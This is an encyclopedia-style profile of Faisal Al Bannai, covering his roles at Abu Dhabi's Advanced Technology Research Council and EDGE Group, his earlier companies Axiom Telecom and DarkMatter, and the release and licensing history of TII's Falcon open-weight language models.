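# Faisal Al Bannai, Secretary General of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council

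## His offices and how the research council works

Faisal Abdulaziz Al Bannai is an Emirati businessman and government official who has run the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) since Abu Dhabi's government created it in 2020. Abu Dhabi is the largest of the United Arab Emirates' seven emirates, and its ruler is also the country's president. Al Bannai has advised the president on research and technology, with the rank of minister, since April 2024. He studied finance at Boston University and earned a master's in shipping trade and finance at City University in the UK. He then founded the phone distributor Axiom Telecom in 1997 and the cybersecurity company DarkMatter in 2014. In 2019 he became the first chief executive of EDGE, the state-owned defence group whose board he now chairs.

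Outside the Gulf, ATRC is best known for Falcon, a family of AI models. Most of them are large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of numbers that store what it has learned. A developer can keep a model closed by offering it only through its own service, or make it open-weight by publishing the parameters for anyone to download and run, even if the training data and code stay private. ATRC's research arm, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), has been publishing the parameters of Falcon models since 2023.

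### The posts he holds

Al Bannai's main post is secretary general of ATRC. In 2020, Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then UAE president, issued Law No. 14 in his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi. The law replaced an older Research and Development Authority with ATRC, according to *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General of Abu Dhabi’s* (2020), a state news agency notice of 27 May republished by the shipbuilder ADSB. Decision No. 13 of 2020 appointed Al Bannai. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, now president, issued that decision, according to the Technology Innovation Institute. He was then crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet.

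In April 2024, Sheikh Mohamed also issued a federal decree appointing Al Bannai his Adviser for Strategic Research and Advanced Technology Affairs. The National's *UAE President issues federal decree to appoint advanced technology adviser* reported that the post carries the rank of minister but mentioned no ministry, budget or power to make rules, so it seems to give him influence without formal authority. Part of the work is diplomatic. During the President's state visit to Germany in September 2026, Al Bannai argued for a technology partnership in a statement published as Al Bayan's *فيصل البناي* (2026). Germany would contribute its engineering, industry and science, and the UAE would contribute its work on AI and autonomous systems and its speed in putting research to use. The two countries would develop technology jointly.

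He also sits on several councils. The most powerful is the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which dates from January 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairs it, and the crown prince is vice-chairman. It is the emirate's highest authority for AI projects, investment and research, according to Al Bayan's *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس* (2026), and sets policies and priorities for all three. Al Bannai was one of eight ordinary members at its meeting of 6 October 2026, where the agenda included the joint UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi and support for open-source models.

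An official biography of July 2025, EDGE Group's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai*, also lists him on the Emirates Research and Development Council, the Smart and Autonomous Systems Council, the board of trustees of Khalifa University and the council of UAE University. The Emirates Research and Development Council is a federal body formed in September 2021 to speed up research across the country. The foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, heads it, according to the Abu Dhabi Space Debate, a conference where Al Bannai spoke. The programme of the 2024 World Governments Summit lists Al Bannai as chairman of AI71, which sells products built on Falcon.

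He still held both main posts on 12 October 2026, when Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026) called him presidential adviser and Secretary General in a report on an ATRC meeting. The latest confirmation that he chairs EDGE is a profile of 1 June 2026, Business Today Middle East's *H.E. Faisal Al Bannai, Chairman, EDGE Group* (2026). The latest evidence for the university seats and the two lesser councils is from July 2025, and for AI71 from 2024, so he may have given some of these up.

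### Who decides

Law No. 14 made ATRC an independent legal entity affiliated with the Executive Council and gave it oversight of all research and development in the emirate, including non-commercial academic work. ATRC can run research programmes, award grants to universities and individuals, sign contracts with foreign institutes, and found or invest in companies. It also proposes general policies and plans and sets research priorities, but these must fit the government's directives. It drafts the standards for approving and financing research contracts, but the standards take effect only if the Executive Council approves them. The chairman of the Executive Council appoints the board that supervises ATRC's operations.

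Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan has chaired ATRC's board from its first meeting in 2020. He has since become crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council. Al Bannai therefore now answers, in effect, to the same person as chairman of the board, as the person who can appoint it, and as head of the cabinet that approves its rules.

According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, Sheikh Khaled set seven fields for applied research at that first meeting, and the board ratified them. The fields were quantum technology, autonomous robotics, cryptography, advanced materials, digital security, directed energy and secure systems. The list emphasised security and did not include AI as a separate field.

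The council's work in 2024 shows Al Bannai's own role more clearly. In July the crown prince reviewed ATRC's plans for three new companies, and in October he approved them (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2024). At the October meeting Al Bannai presented a budget proposal for the next five years, and the board approved the council's budget plan (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2024). So Al Bannai prepares and proposes plans, the crown prince and the board approve them, and Al Bannai carries them out. It is unclear how closely the board questions him, because the official report of the October meeting mentions no vote, disagreement or sum of money. An outsider cannot tell whether the board approves whatever he brings or had rewritten the plan beforehand.

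Less is public about who decides what at the level below. ATRC has a director-general, Shahab Issa Abu Shahab, as well as a Secretary General, and TII has its own chief executive. The announcement of the 2020 law lists the powers of the council as a whole but not those of individual officers. It is therefore unclear whether Al Bannai or TII's chief executive has the final say on hiring, how to divide money among laboratories, or when a Falcon model is ready for release.

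The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council also sets research priorities, which further complicates AI policy. The division between that council and the ATRC may matter less in practice than on paper, because much the same people are involved in both. Sheikh Khaled, Al Bannai and three other senior officials attended both the AI council's October 2026 meeting and the ATRC board meeting described in Aletihad's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (2025).

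### From a client's problem to a company

ATRC handles governance and policy itself and leaves its other work to its arms. In 2020 these were TII, which does applied research, and ASPIRE, which manages programmes. By January 2022 the council had added VentureOne, which turns research results into products and companies. In *Man on a Mission*, a profile in the October 2024 issue of the magazine Inc. Arabia, Al Bannai explained to Aby Sam Thomas how the three fit together.

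A project starts with ASPIRE, whose staff visit possible clients and look for problems that new technology might solve. They work in six sectors: aerospace and space; food and agriculture; healthcare; safety and security; transport; and sustainability, environment and energy. ASPIRE writes a statement of the client's problem and takes it to TII, where researchers work out how they might solve it. The result is a proposal with a timetable and a budget for the client to validate.

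If the client agrees, ASPIRE handles the funding of TII's research and represents the client inside the laboratory. It checks the work against performance targets and can have the plan revised. When the researchers reach a usable result, VentureOne takes over and can license the technology to an existing company or form a new one around it. Al Bannai's scheme is commercially attractive because the client who brought the problem is likely to be the first customer for the solution. Thomas does not say how much of the research money comes from clients and how much from ATRC's own budget. The split matters because a client's interest is much stronger evidence of demand if the client has paid for two years of research than if it has only approved a proposal.

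The later steps are documented for Nabat, a company that restores mangroves with drones and AI. Researchers at TII created its seeding mechanism, which plans the drones' paths and adapts the planting pattern to avoid wasting seed, Aletihad reported. In October 2024, the crown prince approved plans for three ventures, including a "robotics-driven agritech" venture that is evidently Nabat. VentureOne launched Nabat on 12 December 2024 at a mangrove conservation conference in Abu Dhabi, with a plan to conserve and restore thousands of hectares across the UAE over seven years, according to Bernama's *Nabat, New Abu Dhabi Climate Tech Venture, To Use AI And Robotics* (2024).

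Nabat gained a customer the same day, when the Environment Agency – Abu Dhabi (2024) signed a partnership with it at the conference. Shaikha Salem Al Dhaheri, the agency's secretary general, signed on its behalf. The Abu Dhabi Media Office reports that Al Bannai signed too, which suggests that he is directly involved in the council's deals.

ASPIRE's role in Nabat is less clear. The agency may have brought the problem to ASPIRE before the research began, as the scheme requires, or it may have signed up once the technology existed. The agency also had ties to the seller, as it is another arm of Abu Dhabi's government and Al Dhaheri had attended ATRC's first board meeting in 2020. The deal is good evidence that TII's work can be used outside the laboratory, but it does little to show that anyone outside the emirate's government would pay for it.

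QuantumGate, another of the three ventures, followed a similar route a month earlier. It sells data security products meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its technology came from experts at the Technology Innovation Institute, according to the institute's *ATRC’s VentureOne Launches QuantumGate to Secure Data for the Quantum Era* (2024). The third venture, Steer AI, works on autonomous vehicles.

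TACTICA AI, a newer company that presented its products at the ATRC meeting of October 2026, builds on TII technology to combine data from many sources into a live picture for commanders and crisis managers. Its co-founder Chaouki Kasmi is also TII's chief innovation officer. Al Bayan does not mention VentureOne in connection with the company, so it may have been formed without VentureOne, under a looser arrangement.

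Falcon fits the scheme least well. Thomas's account of it does not begin with a client who had a problem. TII built a general model and gave it away, and VentureOne launched AI71 to sell products based on it only in November 2023, some months after the first release. Besides looking for clients, ASPIRE runs public competitions, including an autonomous racing league and an international robotics challenge.

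### His three aims, and the size of the council

Al Bannai told Thomas he has three aims for ATRC. He wants to make Abu Dhabi a place where researchers in advanced technology choose to live. He wants research that solves a current problem for a client, a company or a country, reasoning that successful projects will then bring some economic return. He also wants a local research community with working links to the rest of the world.

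Al Bannai said the UAE had decided that its government research centres "will never be nationalized", by which he meant that their jobs will always be open to foreigners. Such centres in other countries, he said, usually draw 90 to 95 per cent of their staff from their own citizens. He pointed to researchers in the UAE who had received long-term "golden" visas or, in some cases, citizenship. By his count, about 85 per cent of the country's population comes from abroad, which he presents as an advantage in recruiting.

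In October 2024, Al Bannai said that TII had 1,200 researchers in ten centres and that ATRC had research contracts with more than 80 institutes around the world. He added that he didn't believe any other organisation had contracts with 80 universities, which is doubtful, since large national research funders deal with far more than that.

Somewhat newer figures, also from the council, came out of the February 2025 board meeting. Aletihad reported that the number of scientists and researchers had grown by 20 per cent during 2024, but gave no new total. The number of Emirati researchers had grown by just over 9 per cent, to 210. That would make Emiratis roughly one in six of Al Bannai's 1,200 researchers, and their share must have fallen over the year, since the total grew faster. So far the promise has held, but the board has pushed somewhat in the other direction. At its October 2024 meeting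 the crown prince called for a strong focus on developing national talent over the next five years. The council can pursue both goals while it is growing, but this would be harder if its budget stopped rising and each post for an Emirati meant one fewer for a foreigner.

ASPIRE's 32 new agreements in 2024 are the closest thing to a measure of progress on the aim of solving present problems. That total combines proof-of-concept trials, project packages and general frameworks for cooperation, so it can't show how many clients went on to use what TII built. TII also reported exceeding its annual target for putting prototypes into real operating conditions, but the published summary gives neither the target nor the number of prototypes.

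ATRC completed 28 international research projects with universities in 2024 and made government-to-government agreements with Spain, Serbia and Uzbekistan, among others. In July 2026 the UAE joined the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, and ATRC became its national representative there, according to Aletihad's *«أبحاث التكنولوجيا» ممثلاً وطنياً للدولة في مجلس العلوم الدولي* (2026). ATRC, an Abu Dhabi body, therefore represents the whole federation on the council. Al Bannai similarly holds one office from the emirate and another from the President.

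## From DarkMatter to the state defence group EDGE

According to Al Arabiya's *The mobile man who turned to cyber security* (2016), Axiom Telecom began in 1997, after a software venture that Al Bannai had started with three friends stalled. He had found that he could sell British mobile phones to a Dubai car-tinting shop for less than its usual supplier charged. MEED's *Cybersecurity can no longer be treated in isolation* (2018) reported that by 2017 Axiom had a turnover of $2.2 billion and more than 2,500 staff, and the company claimed to distribute up to 40 per cent of all devices sold in the region.

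Al Bannai supplied the state through his second company, DarkMatter, before he became a state official. This account of DarkMatter relies on interviews, business profiles and official biographies, which largely give his side. They show what he wanted the company to be but are a poor guide to what it did, and this account does not assess its conduct.

### DarkMatter

Al Bannai started DarkMatter in Abu Dhabi in 2014 because he thought international security firms served the Gulf badly. He told Anderson (2016), in *DarkMatter's Faisal Al Bannai on forging a global cyber security giant*, that these firms had offices in the region but kept their leading experts in the US, the UK or France, close to their most important customers. DarkMatter would base such experts in the UAE and compete worldwide from there.

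Al Bannai told Anderson that a young company without large "anchor" clients struggles to attract exceptional people, and that working as sole partner to some UAE government bodies had helped DarkMatter to grow. By late 2016 he had hired the former head of Cisco's UAE business, a former head of cloud security at Salesforce and a co-founder of the encrypted messaging app Wickr. Explaining why they came, he said in Thomas's earlier profile, *Follow The Leader*, that pay had to be competitive but that DarkMatter was set apart by work with "nation-scale implications", such as advising on national regulations. By 2018 the staff also included people from Western military and intelligence agencies, among them the US National Security Agency, according to a Reuters interview that BusinessLive published as *DarkMatter, a UAE cyber-security company, is recruiting from the West* (2018).

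DarkMatter sold advice, software and equipment, and advised the UAE's federal cybersecurity agency. In 2016 the company launched a city-wide dashboard that estimated how an attack on one organisation could affect others. Its data-analysis unit joined a 12-week government programme to help Dubai Police solve crimes and track criminals with behavioural, genetic and biological data. In early 2018 it launched Katim, a secure smartphone that it sold directly to governments and companies. Al Bannai said the first few thousand had sold out. In 2019 the company released a tougher version that erased its data if it detected tampering, as DarkMatter's then chief executive explained in Arab News' *Karim Sabbagh, DarkMatter CEO* (2019).

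According to online reports in 2016, DarkMatter was recruiting staff to help with a government surveillance programme. Al Bannai told Anderson that the company did not provide surveillance products and had no plans to, though he did not think it entirely wrong to supply them to law enforcement. In 2018 he told Reuters that DarkMatter gave the government defensive tools and no offensive technology, and that much of the work was making government networks harder to attack or quicker to recover. Neither article checks his description against other evidence.

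In The National's *DarkMatter recruits technology veteran Karim Sabbagh as new CEO* (2018), Al Bannai said DarkMatter's revenue had more than doubled in 2017 to over $400 million. He also said the company was profitable. It had about 650 employees in early 2018 and planned to reach 900 by year-end, but it seems to have fallen short, since Gulf Business' 2019 profile *Faisal Al Bannai* put the number at around 750. These figures come largely from the company and its founder, and none of the articles cites audited accounts.

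About 80 per cent of DarkMatter's revenue came from UAE government contracts, which would have been roughly $320 million in 2017. Al Bannai called the relationship "a pure commercial transaction". Reuters noted that such a relationship was unusual in a country where the state owns or controls nearly all major companies. Karim Sabbagh, the chief executive, said in March 2019 that Al Bannai was the only shareholder, which supports Al Bannai's description. But the company still depended on the government for four-fifths of its revenue. Al Bannai wanted to reduce this dependence, and told MEED that he was aiming for an even split between government and large private customers.

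In April 2018, Al Bannai made Sabbagh, who had run the satellite operator SES, chief executive. Al Bannai became managing director and kept control of strategy. By then he was planning beyond security products. He told MEED that DarkMatter was setting up three research units, for AI, quantum technology and what he called advanced research, to build products for the following three to four years. More than 35 per cent of its staff already worked in research and development. Quantum technology later became one of ATRC's first research fields.

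### The sale of his stake

On 24 October 2019 Al Bannai announced that he planned to sell his entire stake in DarkMatter by the end of the year. Nagraj (2019), in *Founder of UAE's DarkMatter to divest his entire stake in the company*, reported that he was concluding agreements with "multiple parties" for all the group's assets, in the UAE and abroad. The National's *Founder of cybersecurity firm DarkMatter in talks over stake sale* reported that the buyers were private equity firms but did not name them. Neither report gave a price.

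It is less certain that the sale went through as he described. *UAE defence group CEO Faisal Al Bannai sells cyber-consultancy DarkMatter* (2019), a trade-press article of 20 November, describes the sale as done in its headline but as pending in its text.

The Katim name ended up with the state defence group EDGE, which renamed one of its companies, Digital14, as KATIM in 2022, according to EDGE Group's *EDGE Rebrands Its Secure Communications Capability As KATIM* (2022). KATIM sells secure mobile devices, networks, applications and satellite communications. Al Bannai spoke at the launch as EDGE's chairman. The announcement does not mention DarkMatter or explain how EDGE acquired the name, so it doesn't show whether EDGE took over DarkMatter's phone business or, if so, from whom.

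DarkMatter is also missing from the two official biographies of him that EDGE Group issued in November 2024 and July 2025, which name him as the founder of Axiom and list his awards. An older biography from UAE University and Thomas's 2024 profile both name him as DarkMatter's founder. EDGE gives no reason for the omission.

### Chief executive of EDGE

EDGE launched on 5 November 2019, twelve days after Al Bannai announced the sale. He was its first chief executive and founded it only in that sense, though he is sometimes described as having built it. The group combined more than 25 existing companies, some wholly owned by government and others joint ventures, and the government of Abu Dhabi owned all of it, according to Stockbridge in *World-class start-up gives UAE nationals the Edge*. Together, the companies already had about 12,000 employees and $5 billion in annual revenue. An official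 press release, quoted in AIN's *"Edge" Consolidates 25 UAE Defense Companies* (2019), attributed Al Bannai's selection to his start-up background and his record of building businesses on new technologies.

The merger was part of a wider policy. Abu Dhabi had been combining banks, sovereign wealth funds, ports and airports as it adapted to lower oil prices, Bloomberg reported in Gulf Business' *Abu Dhabi creates one of the biggest defence groups* (2019). When AIN asked Al Bannai whether worsening regional security explained the timing, he answered "Not really" and said the country wanted a single strategy for the merged companies so that it could develop its capabilities much faster.

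At the launch, he said the group should give the UAE control of critical defence technology, help the economy prepare for the end of oil, and become an exporter. He planned to have each company specialise and share what it knew, so that no two would develop the same thing. He also wanted to borrow from consumer industry. He cited the recent attack on Saudi Aramco's oil facilities, which he said had used commercially available products costing less than $10,000. If attackers could assemble a weapon that way, he reasoned, a defence company should also look for parts already on the market before inventing its own.

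Al Bannai ran EDGE day to day for a little over two years, and from May 2020 he ran ATRC at the same time. There is little evidence of how well his plan worked in that period. EDGE signed 20 export contracts worth 1 billion dirhams (about $270 million) in 2021, according to Gulf Business' *Faisal Al Bannai* (2022). That was small beside $5 billion in revenue, though two years is a short time in an industry where contracts can take many years to complete.

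### Chairman, and what the group sells

On 31 January 2022, The National's *Abu Dhabi's Edge appoints Faisal Al Bannai as executive chairman of board* reported that he had become executive chairman and that Mansour AlMulla, from the Abu Dhabi state investment company ADQ, had been appointed managing director and chief executive. The group said in its own statement that Al Bannai "remains at the helm", so his role was evidently more than ceremonial. His recent biographies call him chairman rather than executive chairman, and it is unclear how much of the management he still does. Hamad Al Marar, who had run the missiles and weapons division, succeeded AlMulla in February 2024 and took charge of commercial and strategic direction, according to Times Aerospace's *EDGE appoints Hamad Al Marar as group's managing director & CEO*. Al Bannai therefore shares responsibility for EDGE's results since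 January 2022 with two chief executives.

EDGE's products range from warships and guided weapons to drones, electronic warfare equipment and secure communications. Its catalogue grew from 30 products in 2019 to 201 in late 2024, according to EDGE Group (2024), and to more than 250 a year later. One of its largest foreign deals was a 2022 contract worth more than $1 billion to supply Angola with three corvettes, or small warships, according to Shephard's *How UAE defence giant EDGE Group plans to double its exports*. The UAE's own forces remain a major customer. At the Dubai Airshow in November 2025, the UAE ordered 50 Omens, vertical take-off aircraft that EDGE is developing with the American defence company Anduril, according to EDGE Group (2025). In January 2026 the defence ministry ordered 168 unmanned helicopters in two sizes, Binnie (2026) reported in *UMEX 2026*. EDGE also buys companies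 abroad, and in October 2026 it completed the purchase of a controlling stake in the Italian engine maker CMD, according to TradeArabia's *EDGE completes acquisition of CMD to build European propulsion hub* (2026).

EDGE's order backlog, the value of signed contracts that it has yet to fulfil, was $12.8 billion in September 2024. By late April 2026 it had reached $20.4 billion, according to Zawya's *EDGE charts defence manufacturing progress at Make it in the Emirates 2026* (2026), after $7.96 billion of new orders in 2025. The 2026 backlog equals about four years of sales at the present rate. In Zawya's *EDGE reports $25bln in contracts under execution supporting defence industry growth* (2026), Al Marar put contracts under execution at more than $25 billion, spread over seven to twelve years. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the larger one may include work that EDGE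 has already delivered.

It is also uncertain how much of the backlog is foreign. Al Defaiya's *EDGE Group Ends Dubai Airshow with Commitments Valued at Over US$7 Billion* (2025) and EDGE both described a backlog of $21.1 billion as international. But Al Marar said six months later that only around half of the contracts under execution were for export, which would be about $12.5 billion. The $21.1 billion probably included orders from the UAE.

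Sales have grown much less than orders. EDGE's revenue was about $5 billion both at its launch and in 2025, although its staff had risen from 12,000 to 19,000 by May 2026 and it had grown to more than 35 entities. The comparison is rough, since the first figure covered the companies that went into the merger and the group's membership has since changed. Still, these figures do not clearly show the dramatic growth in size that Al Bannai promised in 2019.

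EDGE says its international orders rose from $18.5 million in 2019 to more than $2.1 billion in 2024. Exports made up 76 per cent of sales in 2025, or about $3.7 billion. Al Marar had told Shephard that exports averaged only 20 per cent a year and that he wanted to double that. If EDGE's figures are right, the group has far exceeded his target, and exporting is the launch objective with the clearest evidence of success. Most of that growth came after Al Bannai stepped down as chief executive.

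### Links between EDGE and the research council

ATRC and EDGE share staff and technology as well as Al Bannai. Chaouki Kasmi, now TII's chief innovation officer, was EDGE's president for technology and innovation in 2025. EDGE Group's *Dr Chaouki Kasmi* (2025) and TII's *Dr. Chaouki Kasmi* both list his earlier post as chief researcher of the Directed Energy Research Center. EDGE's page does not name the organisation the centre belonged to, but directed energy is one of TII's research fields.

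EDGE has also built a Falcon model into a product. In February 2025 its space company, FADA, launched TACTICA, a platform that combines satellite images, intercepted signals, sensor data and public information for military and other users. Kasmi called Falcon the platform's "AI orchestrator" in EDGE Group's *EDGE Launches Next-Gen AI-Powered Geospatial Intelligence Platform at IDEX 2025* (2025), and users can give it spoken commands. He credited TII with making the integration possible.

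The name has since appeared on ATRC's side. TII (2026) presented a platform called TACTICAAI at Eurosatory, a defence exhibition in Paris, and Kasmi's company is called TACTICA AI. The similar names and purposes suggest a common origin, but neither EDGE nor TII says whether TACTICAAI was developed from EDGE's platform or who owns the rights to it.

The clearest formal link is a January 2026 agreement between EDGE, TII, the robot maker Micropolis and VentureOne's company SteerAI. Zawya's *EDGE, TII, Micropolis and SteerAI to deploy advanced autonomous logistics platform* (2026) describes a pilot project that uses driverless vehicles to move goods within and between factories. Micropolis supplies the vehicles, SteerAI supplies the software that directs the fleet, TII supplies TACTICAai, which combines data from the different systems, and EDGE integrates the parts. The announcement includes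 no price and no information on whether EDGE is paying TII for its work or whether Al Bannai had any part in the deal.

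## His case for open AI models, and what Falcon released

ATRC gives away its best-known product, the Falcon AI models. In March 2024 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME magazine that a team of 25 had built a Falcon model in Abu Dhabi and trained it on 4,000 chips. The council paid several million dollars for the training. Al Bannai put the model online for free rather than sell access to it, and during 2024 he gave several reasons.

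### Why he gave it away

One reason was reputation. Al Bannai reasoned that if the model was as good as the team believed, the boost to the country's standing would be all the return the government needed. Before Falcon, he told Perrigo, "we were not on the map". Philipp Schmid, a researcher at the AI model-sharing website Hugging Face, agreed that the UAE had not been well known for training models and said this changed more or less overnight.

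TIME named Al Bannai one of the 100 most influential people in AI in September 2024, and wrote that he also expected the release to attract talent and that the plan worked. The release probably did help reputation, and his place on the list is some evidence of that, though a reputation based on one model fades unless later models impress as much. The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. The council's research staff grew in 2024, but people may have come for the pay, the visas or the laboratories, and TIME named nobody who came because of Falcon.

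Al Bannai made a more principled argument to Thomas in October 2024, saying that AI "should not be controlled by the few". He thinks the whole world should be able to use it, and said he had opened Falcon so that more people would collaborate on building it. He had already told TIME that governments need a good open alternative to the big companies' proprietary models.

He argued against depending on those companies at the Open-Source AI Summit, a two-day conference that TII held in Abu Dhabi in November 2024 for more than 300 people. He said that a company that owns a closed model controls both the model and the data users give it, and that "Innovation begins and ends with them", according to Silicon Canals' *Abu Dhabi’s Technology Innovation Institute Inaugurates Open-Source AI Summit*. Anyone can get an open model and build on it.

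This is probably the best part of his case, because it would hold even if Falcon were not the best model available. A hospital that uses a closed model has to send its records to the owner's computers, and the owner can raise the price, change the model or end the service. If it downloads an open model instead, the hospital can run it on its own machines and keep the version it has tested. But it needs machines to do this, and if it rents them from a cloud company, it depends on that company instead, although it can move the model elsewhere.

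Al Bannai has also explained how companies could make money from a free model. He told Thomas that they should build the base model together, and then each should specialise it for a field such as medicine or law and sell the result as a closed product. ATRC's company AI71 does this with Falcon. The plan makes commercial sense, but only the base model stays open. A clinic that buys a closed medical product depends on the seller in much the way he warned about at the summit.

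### What TII has released

TII announced Falcon in March 2023 and published its first large model two months later. The main releases since then are these:

| Date | Model | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B and 7B | 40 billion and 7 billion | Royalties on commercial use above a revenue threshold; Apache 2.0 from June 2023 |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180 billion | TII's own licence; shared hosting needs permission |
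| May 2024 | Falcon 2 11B | 11 billion | TII's own licence, with a use policy |
| August 2024 | Falcon Mamba 7B | 7 billion | TII's own licence, with a use policy |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 1 to 10 billion | TII's own licence, with a use policy |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | up to 34 billion | TII's own licence |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1 Arabic | up to 34 billion | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Falcon H1R 7B | 7 billion | Openly available |
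| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati | 7 billion | Available through Falcon Chat; licence unclear |

The first release's licence, which TII (2023) wrote in May of that year, required anyone who expected to earn revenue from Falcon to apply for permission. They owed royalties only if their revenue passed a certain threshold, according to noze's *Falcon*, a blog post by an Italian technology company. The licence also covered any new model that a developer trained on Falcon's output. In June, noze reports, TII replaced these terms with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell a work for any purpose. TIME's account of a model that Al Bannai decided to give away matches the final terms, but it leaves out the few weeks in which TII tried to charge for the earlier models.

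TII trained Falcon 40B on one trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. In 2024 it turned to much smaller models. One version of Falcon 2 could take in images as well as text. Falcon Mamba used a different design, called a state space model. Most language models compare each new word with all the earlier ones, so the amount of computation grows quickly as a text gets longer. A state space model keeps a running summary of fixed size, so each new word takes about the same amount of computation. Falcon-H1 combines the two designs.

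TII is based in Abu Dhabi but did not release an Arabic Falcon model until May 2025. In Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version Of Its Falcon LLM*, Al Bannai said he was proud that the Arab world's best-performing language model came from the UAE. The model was not yet on the public Arabic leaderboard, so TII supplied all its test results, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*. In January 2026, TII released Falcon-H1 Arabic and Falcon H1R 7B, a small model for reasoning tasks, according to its *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026).

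Falcon-Emirati, the newest language model, builds on Falcon-H1 Arabic. TII trained it on Emirati writing, on standard Arabic texts about the country's culture and heritage, and on synthetic examples of the dialect. It scored 84.83 per cent on Alyah, a test of everyday Emirati speech, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry, Al Bayan reported in October 2026. Every other open model in the comparison scored lower. TII also wrote the test, which it published in January, according to Hugging Face.

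### The 2023 ranking, and where Falcon stands now

Falcon is known largely for its rankings on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported at the time that Falcon 40B had overtaken Meta's LLaMA there. According to Thomas, Falcon 40B stayed in first place for two months. Falcon 180B later ranked first among open models that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

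At the time, the leaderboard averaged a model's scores on four multiple-choice tests. They covered school science, common sense about everyday situations, knowledge of 57 academic and professional subjects, and the ability to avoid popular misconceptions. Falcon led other open models on these short questions, but the tests did not measure how well a model wrote programs, handled a long document or carried out a task with several steps. Hugging Face replaced the tests with harder ones in 2024 and closed the leaderboard in 2025.

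Falcon Mamba also came first on Hugging Face in August 2024, but only among open state space models, a far smaller field.

Al Bannai did plan to compete with the biggest companies again. In September 2024 TIME reported that he was working on a larger multimodal model (one that handles images or sound as well as text) to rival OpenAI's GPT-4o. None of the releases in the table fits that description. Falcon 3, released three months later, had at most 10 billion parameters.

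TII has since handled speech and images in small, separate models. Along with Falcon-Emirati, it launched Falcon-ASR, which turns speech in six languages and dialects into text, and a model that reads Arabic documents. Falcon-ASR has 1.6 billion parameters, but on Emirati speech it beat a multimodal model with 30 billion, according to Al Bayan. It is unclear whether TII abandoned the large model or is still working on it. Al Bannai had also told TIME that he wanted better performance from less, and TII has clearly pursued that. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) reported that the model outperformed larger open models in many cases.

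Falcon 180B, still the largest model in the table, is three years old. Abu Dhabi's leading open model now comes from a different institution, the Institute of Foundation Models, which is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. On 3 September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

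*K2-Horizon*, by the institute's K2 Team (2026), compares that model with four other recent open-weight models. It came first or second on most tests of coding and tool use, and its main weakness was expert-level science. None of the other four was a Falcon model; TII has no recent model of that size.

That leaves Falcon with small models and Arabic, and it has competition in Arabic too. Less than three weeks after Falcon-Emirati came out, *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported that the same university and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42 had developed Jais 3. Jais can transcribe standard Arabic and dialects from 19 Arab countries, whereas the newest Falcon models focus on the Emirati dialect.

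### How open Falcon is

People disagree about whether Falcon counts as open source. Falcon 40B qualified once TII adopted the Apache 2.0 licence, but Falcon 180B did not, according to Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), an opinion piece by Alek Tarkowski. He compared its release to that of Meta's Llama 2, which he called a prime case of "openwashing" because Meta described the model as open source while its licence withheld some of the freedoms the term implies. TII was a little more careful, calling Falcon 180B "open access", but Tarkowski found that term confusing too.

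He had two objections to the licence. It restricted what people could do with the model, though he was inclined to accept this as a way of managing risk. It also barred cloud companies from selling access to a shared copy of Falcon 180B without a separate licence from TII. TII explained that other companies could still use the model in their own tools and run it on their own or rented machines. Cloud companies could also rent out machines on which a customer ran a private copy. The restriction on shared access mattered most to small developers, who usually find it cheaper to pay for a shared copy than to rent enough hardware for a model of that size.

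Tarkowski suspected that the clause protected Amazon, because TII had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud and Amazon offered the model there. He acknowledged that no details of their arrangement were public, so this remains a guess. The clause fits badly with Al Bannai's later argument about control, since it let TII decide who could sell the model as a service.

TII dropped the hosting clause from the licences it wrote in 2024. They give users a permanent, free right to copy, change and pass on the models (TII, 2024). Developers can put their own terms on what they build, as Al Bannai's idea of a shared base requires, but they have to credit TII, obey its use policy and bind their own customers to it. TII can change the policy later, and users must follow the latest version. The policy is short and the power to change it may never matter, but a company that downloads Falcon is still bound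 by some of TII's rules, which it would not be under Apache 2.0. TII's *Falcon H1 7B Base* also lists one of TII's own licences, so the return to custom terms after Falcon 40B seems to be settled practice.

The bigger difference from K2 Horizon is in the data. TII's licences define a model's "source" to include its training datasets, but say that TII supplies the models in "Object form only", meaning as finished parameters. TII did publish about 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, the filtered web text used to train the first Falcon models. This was a valuable contribution, but Falcon 40B was trained on a trillion tokens.

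Eric Xing, founder of the Institute of Foundation Models, told Reuters that researchers would be able to retrace how the K2 Horizon models developed and reproduce the results, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026). But Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German site KIberblick, found that the training data was still missing one day after the launch.

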